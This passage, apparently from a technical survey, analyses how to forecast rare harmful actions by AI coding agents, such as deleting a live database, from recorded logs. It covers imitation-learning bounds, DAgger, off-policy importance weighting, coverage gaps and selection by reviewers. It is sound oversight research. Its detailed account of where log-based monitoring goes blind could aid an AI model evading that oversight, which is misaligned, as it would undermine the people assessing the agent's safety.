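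A model can easily look excellent and still be useless for predicting a rare harmful action. Suppose a model matches the agent exactly, except that it does something harmless wherever the agent might delete a database. Its total variation distance from the agent over whole sessions is 0.001 percentage points, which is too small for any ordinary accuracy test to detect. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 recorded sessions contain no deletion, in which case the model fits them at least as well as the true policy.

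Reducing the one-step error enough to solve this is not feasible. For the sum of 100 one-step errors to be no more than half the true rate, the average error would have to be below one in 20 million, but the whole record has only one million steps. A guarantee about the ratio between the predicted and true probabilities would be more useful for rare events, but errors in ratios multiply from step to step, so importance weights also become less reliable as the number of steps grows.

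### Asking the agent about the model's mistakes

When a model reaches situations where nobody recorded the agent's choice, one remedy is to ask the agent what it would do there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first fits a model to ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the model, and the agent labels every situation the model reaches with the action the agent would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data and fits the next model to everything collected so far. It did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

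The guarantee uses a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If ε now measures the model's error in the situations that the model itself reaches, then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + uHε.

A wrong command that wastes one step has a u of about 1. Overwriting the only copy of a file may ruin the rest of the session, and then u can be as large as H. With u = 5, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5, while the bound for behaviour cloning is 10. DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. It also depends on how well the best single model in the family can fit all the situations collected along the way.

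In forecasting, the agent takes the expert's place. Anyone who can run the coding agent can give it a history that the behaviour model produced, sample the agent's next action, and add that action to the training data. An observer who has only logs cannot do this. If the loss is 1 whenever the model's action differs from the one the agent would choose in the same situation, and 0 otherwise, then u is at most 1. The expected number of such mismatches in the model's own runs is then Hε, or 0.1 over 100 steps. Training on this data makes the simulated sessions realistic even after they leave the agent's path, but they may still leave it about as often as before.

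Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that even unlimited freedom to ask along the way does not always help. They consider a setting with |S| possible states at each step and N demonstrations, and show that for every learning method there is some environment and expert for which the expected shortfall is at least of the order

|S|H²/N.

A learner that can question the expert throughout N runs faces the same limit as one that receives N finished demonstrations. A 2021 paper explains informally why the shortfall grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in a run. If there are |S| possible states, the learner has a chance of about |S|/N at each step of being in a state where it has never seen the expert act. The chance that this has happened by step t is about |S|t/N, and summing over all H steps gives a multiple of |S|H²/N. Doubling the horizon therefore requires four times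 as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall constant.

This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because in the hard environments a learner that makes a mistake can't recover, so u is about as large as H and uHε becomes H²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) also pointed out that Ross and Bagnell's worst case was weaker than it looked. It showed that a copy with a given error rate could do badly, but behaviour cloning learns the task in that example perfectly from a single demonstration.

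Knowing the environment's rules helps. A driver who knows how the car responds can steer back onto the road even if no demonstration shows anyone leaving it. Rajaraman and colleagues gave an efficient method whose shortfall is at most of the order |S|H^(3/2)/N, and proved that with three or more states no method can improve on H^(3/2)/N in general. At 100 steps, H^(3/2) is a tenth of H².

### How the horizon can drop out

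Rohatgi and colleagues start from a theorem that two of them had proved with another colleague in 2024, and it seems to conflict with everything above. Suppose we fit the model by log-loss, which penalises it by −log of the probability it gave to each recorded action. Let Π be the set of candidate policies, n the number of recorded trajectories, and δ the chance we accept of being unlucky with the data. If the agent's true policy is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

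D²(P_π̂, P_π) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here D is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and is never smaller than the total variation distance. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded sessions and δ = 5%, D² is at most 0.0034, so D is at most 0.058. The model's probability for any event in a session is then within 5.8 percentage points of the true probability. The formula does not include the horizon, so this bound is the same whether the sessions last 100 steps or 10,000.

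The two theorems are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the one-step error and ask what happens as sessions get longer. The log-loss theorem fixes the number of sessions, so longer sessions provide more evidence. Suppose a candidate disagrees with a predictable agent at one step in a thousand. A 10-step session reveals a disagreement about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-step session does so 63% of the time. The candidates that still fit the record after longer sessions therefore have smaller one-step errors, which cancels the growth in error from the extra steps.

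The cancellation requires that the number of candidates doesn't grow with the horizon H. This is reasonable if the agent follows one rule throughout, as a language model with fixed weights does. In the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so a learner can't use what it sees at step 3 to predict step 60. The logarithm of the number of candidates then grows in proportion to H. The total error over a session can also be as large as H, whereas the log-loss theorem applies to a score between 0 and 1 for the whole session. Multiplying these two factors of H gives H² again.

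The Hellinger distance also gives a somewhat tighter bound for rare events. If p is the true probability of an event and p̂ is the model's, the theorem implies |√p̂ − √p| ≤ D. If D is 0.058, the model's probability for the one-in-100,000 deletion can't exceed 0.37%, whereas total variation alone would allow 5.8%. But 0.37% is still more than 370 times the true rate, and the model could also assign the deletion a probability of zero.

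### When no candidate matches the agent

The theorem requires the true policy to be among the candidates, which is a strong assumption when modelling an AI agent. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two common ways for it to fail. The agent may use its full history while the model uses only the current situation, as when a finite-state machine stands in for a language model. Or the agent may be a large network and its model a much smaller one. Anyone who forecasts a frontier system with a smaller model has the second problem, and often the first as well.

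When no candidate model matches the agent exactly, the error can again grow with the number of steps, H. Rohatgi and colleagues construct families of models in which the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the agent, but fitting by log-loss selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to the maximum possible. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, a model fitted to 100-step sessions may end up near 0.01, which raises the possible error in an event's probability from about 1 percentage point to about 10. More data doesn't help, because log-loss selects the worse candidate even with an unlimited record. The result can be much worse still if some candidates give zero probability to things the agent does.

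In principle, a better fitting method could avoid this growth. An estimator from the statistical literature keeps the final squared distance within a constant multiple of the best candidate's, whatever the horizon H, but it requires solving an optimisation problem that is impractical at any realistic size. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as DAgger-style methods do, can do worse by a factor proportional to H. For a simple family of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of this growth. With only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any fixed K.

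So the record can contain enough information to choose a good model of the agent's long runs, but it may be impossible to extract that information with reasonable effort. This differs from the problem of the missing coin levels, where the record never contained the information.

### Continuous actions

So far, a step has counted as right if the model chooses the same action as the agent. This works for commands and tokens, but a steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, and a model will practically never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a smooth curve from n exact samples. The typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but the probability of being exactly right stays at zero. ε in Ross and Bagnell's formula would then be 1, making the bound useless.

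What matters now is whether small deviations shrink or grow. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' examples, x is how far a system has drifted from its target, u is the control action, and

x_{t+1} = ξρx_t + u_t.

The learner knows ρ, which is greater than 1, but ξ may be +1 or −1. An expert who knows ξ keeps x at zero, so the learner cannot infer ξ from the demonstrations. Close to zero, a smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx, and each step multiplies the drift by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on ξ. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of ρ or more. If ρ is 1.1, a drift of 0.001 can exceed 1 after 73 steps. This is the identification problem again, except that here a tiny error is enough to bring the model to states where the value of ξ matters.

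Their main theorem is more surprising because it concerns stable systems, in which disturbances die away if nobody interferes. The expert is smooth, predictable and stable too. Let ε_n be an error that some method can achieve on the expert's own situations from n demonstrations. If the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and produces a smooth policy that ignores the past and has the same randomness everywhere, its error when it acts is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

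1.05^H · ε_n,

up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. If the system itself may be unstable, the factor becomes 2^H, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can escape it. An initial error of 0.001 then reaches the ceiling in about ten steps, leaving constants aside.

Their experiment on a hard stable system gives reason to doubt that error on held-out steps is a good measure of a behaviour model. As training went on, that error fell, but the policy performed worse when it was allowed to act. Random actions did better than every policy the researchers trained, because random disturbances died away while the learned policies fed their own errors back into the system.

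*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that roboticists already use. In the first, action chunking, the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at the results in between. If the system is stable when left alone, disturbances have time to fade before the policy can react to them badly. For long enough chunks, the squared error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however many steps the trajectory has. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The policy must execute the whole chunk, since predicting ten actions and then reconsidering after the first does not give this benefit.

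The second remedy works for unstable systems, provided that the expert can stabilise them and that everything is smooth. The researcher adds noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, but records the actions the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations, which the clone can learn to reproduce. Some demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because a policy fitted only to noisy ones has an extra error from the drift. In a simulated running task, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, methods such as DAgger could do worse than plain noise because the early policies led to unhelpful situations. Simchowitz and colleagues had reached a related conclusion, that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's own trajectories are spread out widely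 enough.

A coding agent's commands are discrete, so the exponential theorems don't apply to them directly. Someone who can run the agent could still try a simple experiment based on the noise remedy, occasionally replacing a command with a harmless wrong one in a sandbox and recording what the agent does next.

### Do language-model agents recover?

The bounds with u show how much error growth depends on recovery, and several studies have measured recovery in language-model agents. These studies count the agent's mistakes at its task, not a forecaster's mistakes about the agent. But if an agent seldom undoes its mistakes, a forecast that misses the first one will probably be wrong about the rest of the run.

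*ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks that need many rounds of tool use. A stronger model judged the steps and found errors in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps, and about 14% of the runs with errors ended with all of them corrected. Larger models may well do better, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed software and computer-use runs and found a similar pattern. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own. A behaviour model could therefore predict the final action correctly and still be wrong about whether the task succeeded.

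An agent's mistakes can also cause more mistakes, because they stay in the history it uses to choose its next action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that the agent repeated or built on its earlier errors in roughly 20% of annotated failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% on the shopping tasks of WebShop, and 48% on the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld. These are estimates from a manual reading, and it is often debatable which steps count as correct. If the pattern is real, a behaviour model that leaves out one early error will also predict too few later ones.

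The usual calculation, which assumes that every step fails independently, is unreliable for agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The survey suggests that most runs either go fine or derail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, only 37% of 100-step runs have no errors. If instead half the steps are wrong in one run out of fifty and the other runs are perfect, 98% have no errors. The average one-step error is the same in both cases, so the owner would have to look at whole runs to tell them apart.

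### The first step

All these theorems assume that the model's runs begin the way the recorded ones did. Rohatgi and colleagues use one fixed distribution of opening contexts, and Simchowitz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues likewise draw the first state from the same distribution in the demonstrations and in the test. Without that assumption, the side-by-side argument fails before it starts, because ε₁ is an average over histories that the record contains. If a share w of future sessions begins in conditions without coverage, the most we can say is

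TV ≤ w + ε₁ + … + ε_H,

where the ε's describe only the other sessions. For w = 5% and the earlier figures, the 10% margin becomes 15%.

DAgger collects data in the states the model reaches, but it always starts from the same conditions, and added noise reaches only states near the expert's usual paths. If someone also records the agent in a sandbox from a new starting condition, the theorems apply to sessions that start that way. Under the owner's plan, every session starts with credentials and without a reviewer, so w is 1 for a model fitted only to the existing logs, and its forecast may be wrong from the first action.

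## What can logs of one policy say about another policy or setting?

To fit a behaviour model, the owner needs recordings of the agent in question, but often the available recordings are of something else. For example, the coding agent's developer may release a new version next week, when all 10,000 recorded sessions come from the old one. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy, called the target, would perform, using data that another policy produced. Researchers developed it largely for fields such as medicine and education, where trying out a new policy is expensive or risky.

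Off-policy evaluation usually aims to estimate a policy's average total reward. If a forecaster sets the reward to 1 for a session in which the agent overwrites a file without asking and to 0 for any other session, the average reward is the share of sessions with such an overwrite. The estimate is then a forecast of that share for an agent nobody has run.

### Which probabilities to compare

The basic method, importance sampling, keeps the recorded sessions but counts some of them more heavily than others. Each session τ gets an importance weight

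w(τ) = P_target(τ) / P_record(τ),

which is its probability under the target process divided by its probability under the process that produced the record. If f(τ) is the outcome of a session, the estimate from n sessions is

(1/n) · Σ w(τ_i) f(τ_i).

This is right on average, because a session's probability under the recording process times its weight is its probability under the target process.

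A session's probability is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so the weight depends on which of them has changed. If the logs come from an older version of the agent in the same environment, the environment's terms cancel and leave

w = ∏ π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

The owner then doesn't need to know how the terminal behaves, only how probable each recorded command was under both versions.

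If the logs come from several other agents, the denominator is a mixture. If 70% of the sessions come from agent A and 30% from agent B, it is 0.7 times the session's probability under A plus 0.3 times its probability under B. These probabilities may be unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with logs that mix prompting strategies, sampling settings and agent versions. Its method generates new trajectories from a learned model and steers them towards the target agent. The result matches the target exactly only if the model has captured the unknown logging policy and the steering is at full strength. In practice, the user has to tune the strength.

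Rawat explains that the weights can be read causally only if the logged actions do not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome. A language model's log can meet this condition if it contains everything the model read. Records of human operators may not meet it, because an operator may have acted on an unrecorded phone call.

If the same agent moves to another environment, the policy terms cancel instead, and the weight compares the probabilities of the observations:

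w = ∏ p_new(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) / p_old(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Logs of a policy in one setting can be reweighted to predict its behaviour in another without knowing the policy, but this requires knowing how likely each error message or user request is in both settings. That is realistic mainly when only the mix of tasks differs, because each logged run's weight is then its task type's frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one.

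Here is the calculation for a new version and a single decision. When a file name was already in use, the old version overwrote the file in 10% of cases and asked the user in the other 90%. The new version's probabilities are 30% and 70%. The record has 1,000 such clashes. Of the 100 overwrites, 50 destroyed someone's work, and so did 18 of the 900 cases in which the agent asked, for a loss rate of 6.8%. Overwrites get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and questions a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so the estimate for the new version is

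(3 × 50 + 0.78 × 18) / 1,000 = 16.4%.

This assumes that an overwrite does as much damage when the new version chooses it as when the old one did.

### What the weights cost over a long session

Weights average 1, but when they are uneven, a few sessions dominate the estimate and make it noisy. The mean squared weight measures how uneven they are. Dividing the number of logs by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of runs of the new version that would be equally informative. In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × 0.78² = 1.44, so the 1,000 clashes give an effective sample size of about 690.

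A session's weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small differences build up quickly. If the old version chose evenly between two commands at every step and the new one picks the first 66% of the time, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by about 1.1. At 1.1 per step, the mean squared weight is 117 after 50 steps, and 10,000 logs are worth about 85 independent runs. After 100 steps it is nearly 13,800, and the same logs are worth less than one run. The probability of a language model's command is also a product, with one factor per token, so for a 50-token command a mean squared ratio of 1.002 per token is enough to reach 1.1 per step.

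*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that under mild conditions the weight of practically every session tends to zero as sessions get longer, although the average stays at 1. In the two-command example, the median weight after 100 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The average depends on rare sessions with enormous weights, which the record may not contain. The paper also proves that, if the ratios at each step are bounded, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

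Analysts usually compute the effective sample size from the observed weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. The formula never returns less than 1, and with 10,000 of the 100-step logs it would typically return a few dozen, because the sessions that would reveal the problem are too rare to appear.

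Later commands can't affect an earlier overwrite, so an estimator can weight each reward by only the ratios up to that step. This often lowers the variance, but Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step process in which it raises the variance from 0.23 to 0.27. The product of all the ratios can give a lower variance when errors at different steps offset one another.

Anyone who can run the new version may prefer to do so rather than rely on logs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that off-policy evaluation normally assumes the target policy can't be run, whereas generating text with a language model is cheap and expert grading is expensive. But running a coding agent with access to live systems can also be expensive or dangerous.

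### Combining the weights with a model

An analyst can also fit a model of the outcomes and use it to predict what would happen under the new policy. Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and then uses the weighted logs to correct the model's errors.

In the name-clash example, suppose the model predicts a loss in 40% of overwrites, when the true figure is 50%, and correctly predicts 2% after a question. The model alone gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% = 13.4%. But the record has 50 losses after overwrites where the model predicted 40. With a weight of 3, the ten extra losses add 3 percentage points, which gives the right answer of 16.4%. If instead the model is right and the weight is wrong, say 2 rather than 3, the answer is still 16.4%, because the model's errors average out to zero whatever their weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional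 Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) shows that for long sequences of decisions, too, the estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are correct.

If both are wrong, their errors multiply. With both mistakes above, the estimate is 15.4%, compared with 13.4% from the model alone and 11.4% from the wrong weights alone.

Extreme weights can still ruin a doubly robust estimate. Mehrabi and Wager cap the weights, which introduces a small bias but removes much of the noise. Their example is a queue whose new management brings in more customers. The longer the queue, the more its frequency under the new management exceeds its frequency in the record, so the ratio of the two has no upper limit. If the mean squared ratio is still finite, the capped estimator's error shrinks at the usual rate as data accumulate; otherwise it shrinks more slowly.

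### The coverage coefficient

Theorists often summarise the mismatch between a record and a target policy by its worst case. The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is

C = max d_target(s, a) / d_record(s, a),

where d is how often a process reaches situation s and takes action a at a given step, and the maximum is over all steps, situations and actions.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument for why the coverage coefficient, C, matters. If the new version would run a migration script in one session out of 100 and the old version ran it in one out of 10,000, C is at least 100. Suppose the script either always destroys data or never does. The new version's loss rate differs by one percentage point between these two cases, but an evaluator can tell them apart only from logs that contain the script, and would need about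 10,000 of the old version's logs to expect even one. When there are few possible situations and actions, C determines how many logs an evaluation needs.

If the old version never ran the script, C is infinite. The script's contribution to the loss rate is then not identified without further assumptions, and as Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, point out, more logs from the same policy can't fill the gap. (An analyst can still bound the rate by assuming the best and then the worst about the missing part.)

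In this case, importance sampling gives every recorded session a weight of zero, because none could occur under the owner's plan. It therefore estimates the rate of database deletions as zero, with no visible sign of failure.

An average weight below 1 can reveal missing coverage. With unlimited logs, the average equals the share of the target's sessions that the recording process could have produced. That share is 0 for the owner's plan, and it would be 0.95 if 5% of future sessions lacked coverage. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, but this forces the average to 1 and hides a partial gap. The check is also less reliable for long sessions, because an average below 1 may only mean that the logs don't yet include the rare sessions with large weights.

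Li and colleagues' remedy is to add a limited number of test runs, which they call probes, chosen to complement the logs. Their method looks for the probe policy that minimises the mean squared weight of logs and probes together, allowing only for situations that a policy can actually reach. A few probes can help a great deal. If the new version would spend 5% of its steps in situations the logs never reach, the mean squared weight is infinite. If 1% of the combined data comes from those situations, and the rest matches the target, it falls to

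0.05²/0.01 + 0.95²/0.99 = 1.16.

The method gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other ways of choosing probes in two simulated environments and a driving study based on real-world logs. For the coding agent, the probes could be the unwatched sessions with a fake database described earlier.

### When the whole history matters

A coverage coefficient for individual situations can stay small while the weights for whole sessions become very large. Which of the two limits the forecast depends on whether the past still matters once the current situation is known. In a Markov process it doesn't, because the current situation and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

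In the two-command example, if the choice of command does not affect later situations, the old and new versions face the same distribution of situations at every step. The expected number of overwrites is a sum over steps, so the analyst can estimate the term for step 80 using only that step's ratio, without the 79 before it. The mean squared weight is 1.1 at every step, so 10,000 logs are about as informative as 9,100 runs of the new version, however long the session. More generally, in a Markov process, the analyst can replace the product of past ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the new and old policies reach a situation and take a given action there. The analyst can then pool sessions that reach the same situation by different routes.

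Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, calculated the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator, including a doubly robust one, can achieve with many logs. If choices and responses may depend on the whole history, this error grows exponentially with the number of steps, as long as the two policies keep differing and the outcomes aren't constant. In a Markov process, it grows at most with the square of the number of steps, provided that the ratio for each situation and action stays bounded.

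That proviso matters more as sessions get longer, because the two policies may lead to increasingly different situations. Kallus and Uehara's *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) considers processes that run indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. If the rules can change over time, reliable evaluation is possible in general only when the two policies are similar enough. If the process is Markov and its rules never change, longer sessions help because the mean squared error can shrink in inverse proportion to the total number of recorded steps, and a single long log can be enough. This result also requires that the influence of the starting point fade over time, and that the new policy's long-run share of time in any situation be at most a fixed multiple of the old policy's.

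A language-model agent that reads its whole transcript resembles the history-dependent case. Treating the entire history as the current situation makes any process Markov, but Kallus and Uehara note that this gains nothing. No two long histories are the same, so the ratio for a situation is again the full product of the per-step ratios.

To do better, an analyst has to assume that a shorter summary, such as the state of the files plus the last few messages, determines both what the agent does and what happens next. This is a hypothesis about the agent. Some agents' software makes part of it true by showing the model only recent steps. But if the agent skips a confirmation at step 70 because the user's message at step 3 sounded impatient, predictions based on a summary that omits that message will be wrong however many logs there are.

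Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly one language model reaches situations that are missing from another's logs. Using two small models from the same family, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, Gonuguntla ran live sessions on software-repair tasks. He rebuilt the environment exactly as it was 30% or 70% of the way through a session, then let the other model continue. In a control run, the original model continued instead, since even the same model doesn't always repeat itself.

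After an early swap, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77% of cases. In the control runs, the first command differed in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger. Only 3 to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched a situation the new model reached. Late swaps diverged less, probably because much of the work was already done.

The study also tested a shortcut that uses no weights, which predicts the result of a swap from the second model's own log on the same task. The shortcut was wrong in all five cases where it predicted a success or one occurred. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are very few, and these models solved almost none of the tasks, so the action counts are the stronger evidence. Gonuguntla concludes that importance weights would collapse over 50 steps. Coverage is also a problem, because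 a command can be any string of text, and one model may give almost no probability to the exact string that another writes. Treating equivalent commands as the same would help, but someone would have to decide which are equivalent.

### Good coverage and the right candidates

The number of logs needed can grow exponentially with the horizon H even when neither poor coverage nor a long history is the obstacle. Jia and colleagues prove that this can happen when the process is Markov, the coverage coefficient is moderate, and the forecaster has a short list of candidate answers that includes the right one.

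Their candidates are value functions, which give the expected total reward still to come from each situation, for instance the number of overwrites the agent has yet to make. Their hard problems have only two candidates and two possible actions, the logs are complete sessions from a single policy, and the coverage coefficient grows no faster than H³. Yet every method needs a number of sessions exponential in H on at least one such problem.

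The proof relies on there being so many situations that hardly any appears twice in the logs. The forecaster therefore has to group similar situations, and can judge similarity only by whether both candidates assign them the same values. But situations with equal values can lead to different next situations. In the example behind the theorem, the target policy leaves a certain group for good within two steps. The old policy's logs mix the situations inside that group in misleading proportions, so the target policy seems to stay there with a probability of at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) per step, which is 97% when H is 100. The share of logged sessions still in the group roughly halves at each step. At later steps, the forecaster therefore needs data about the group even though the target policy is never in it by then and the logs almost never contain it.

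In *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) found a similar obstacle when the true value of every situation is a weighted sum of d known features. Even when the logs cover all the features as evenly as possible, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with d. In the hard case, situations are arranged in levels, the value increases by a constant factor at each level, and only the bottom level gives any information about the values. With a factor of 1.8, an error of 0.00001 in the bottom value becomes an error of about 1.3 twenty levels higher. If the logs cover the features slightly less well, they may omit the bottom level altogether, and then even infinite data are not enough.

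These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real agents resemble them. They do show that there is no guarantee even when the logs cover the relevant features and one of our candidates is right. The data required also depend on what the candidates describe. Jia and colleagues note that if the candidates are models of the environment and one of them is true, the amount of data required depends only on the coverage coefficient and the number of candidates. For a terminal connected to the internet, a list of such models would be impractically long.

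### Comparing agents without running them

*Agent Behavior Maps* uses the same probability ratios for a more modest purpose, finding out which agents behave alike. It takes a fixed set of recorded trajectories, gives each model the history before every recorded step, and computes the log probability that the model assigns to the recorded action. Subtracting the model's average from these values gives a long list of coordinates, which shows which recorded actions are relatively likely under that model. Two models are close on the map if their lists are similar.

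The difference between two models' log-probabilities at a step is the logarithm of the importance ratio. Logarithms add up over a session where the ratios multiply, so the distances don't explode in the same way. The quantity the authors want to recover is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' trajectories: the average log-ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two agents when the first one runs. For nearly identical agents, it is about half the sum of the squared log-ratios over the steps. The theorem limits the error of the map's estimate to

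ε³T/6 + λTε²/2 + μ²/(2T),

for trajectories of T steps. (The general version allows for varying lengths.) Here ε is the largest log-ratio at any step, and μ is the average total log-ratio on the recorded trajectories. λ is the mismatch term, the total variation distance between the recorded trajectories and those the agents would produce themselves. A finite set of trajectories adds a sampling error.

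Under these assumptions the divergence can't exceed ε²T/2. The first two error terms are ε/3 and λ as fractions of that maximum. If no log-ratio exceeds 0.1, meaning the two agents' probabilities never differ by more than about 10%, and λ is 0.2, these terms add up to about 23% of the maximum. The guarantee is uninformative if λ is 1, meaning the agents would never produce the recorded trajectories, or if ε reaches 3, meaning one agent may be 20 times as likely as the other to take some action. Two different language models can easily differ that much. The scores also can't be used to determine λ, because that would require the agents' own trajectories, which the method is meant to do without.

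For models that do differ that much, the support is empirical. Eight models attempted a common set of text-based household tasks, and every model scored every trajectory, so the divergence could be measured directly for all 28 pairs. The map's distances ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95, but overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5. The recorded trajectories in this test came from the eight models themselves, which reduced the mismatch. With other reference trajectories, the rank correlation was 0.88.

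The success predictions for 100 models mentioned earlier came from this map. Each model's success rate was predicted from its position and the measured rates of the other 99. In the household environment that supplied the trajectories, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with actual success, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size, and the typical error was 9 percentage points. The advantage was smaller in a second text-based environment, where the correlations were 0.76 to 0.78 for position and 0.71 for size. On web-browsing tasks, size predicted success better than position alone, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.56 at best. Combining size with the map's coordinates gave a correlation of 0.81 with average success across the three other environments, compared with 0.72 for size alone.

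These results apply better to new agents than to new settings. Predicting one model's success on the web tasks required first running the other 99 models on them. The owner could similarly score next week's version on old logs and look up how the most similar agents have behaved with credentials and no reviewer. This would require similar agents that someone was willing to run under those conditions.

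Neighbours on the map act alike. In the household tasks, a model's whole sequence of actions resembled those of its five nearest neighbours about twice as much as those of the five models closest to it in size, and more than those of the five closest in success rate. The resemblance faded by about the thirtieth neighbour, so the map shows which agents are similar but can't measure how different two distant agents are.

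The authors also tested whether the map could predict the effect of new combinations of changes. They changed the software around a model, for example by adding a planning step or a search through earlier steps, and recorded how each change moved the model on the map. For pairs of changes on customer-service tasks, the sum of the two separate movements was close to the movement from both changes together in length and direction (a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction). On household tasks the match was weaker, at 0.63.

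All these positions depend on the recorded trajectories, so the map can't show how policies differ in situations that the trajectories never reach. It would put the coding agent's two candidate policies from earlier at the same point, even though only one of them ever deletes a live database.

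## What changes when the recorded situations were selected?

Labour surveys record wages only for people who have jobs. Suppose ten women could earn $8, $9 and so on up to $17 an hour, and each takes a job only if it pays at least $12. The survey then contains six wages averaging $14.50, although the average for all ten women is $12.50. Surveying ten million such women would not reduce the $2 error.

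Selection can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose another ten women are offered the same wages as the first ten, but have small children and work only for $15 or more. Their recorded wages average $16. Anyone comparing the two groups' recorded wages would wrongly conclude that having small children raises a woman's pay by $1.50.

These errors come from selection, which is any process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the record. Several such processes usually shape an agent's logs. Users give the agent the tasks they trust it with and do the delicate ones themselves. Reviewers stop the sessions that worry them, as they did 1,000 times with the coding agent. The agent's own choices also affect what is recorded. If it hands a database migration back to the user whenever the instructions look unclear, its record will contain only migrations whose instructions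 looked clear. If its owner then forbids it to hand work back, it will also have to carry out migrations with unclear instructions, which the record does not cover.

Importance weights can correct for selective recording if the analyst knows how likely each case was to be recorded. Nobody knows these probabilities when recording depends on a reviewer stepping in because something looks wrong.

### When the log contains the reason

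If a sample differs from the population only in how common certain observed features are, a well-known solution is to reweight the sample to match the population (Andrews and Oster, 2017, *Weighting for External Validity*).

Suppose the coding agent's logs show whether each session worked in a shared folder. Of the 10,000 completed sessions, 1,000 did, and the agent overwrote a file in 11 of them. It overwrote a file in 9 of the other 9,000. Reviewers stopped another 1,000 sessions early, 800 of which were in shared folders. The 1,000 completed shared-folder sessions therefore represent 1,800, so each gets a weight of 1.8. The 9,000 others represent 9,200, so each gets a weight of 1.02. The weighted number of overwrites is 11 × 1.8 + 9 × 1.02, or about 29, which is 0.26% of all 11,000 sessions, compared with an unweighted rate of 0.20% in the completed sessions.

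This calculation assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of session had some chance of running to the end. It also assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among sessions with the same recorded features, whether a reviewer stopped a session is unrelated to how it would have ended. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how accurate and fair an algorithm for decisions such as bail or loans can be when outcomes are known only for some people. They prove that these two assumptions identify the answer, and they derive bounds that hold under any selection rule.

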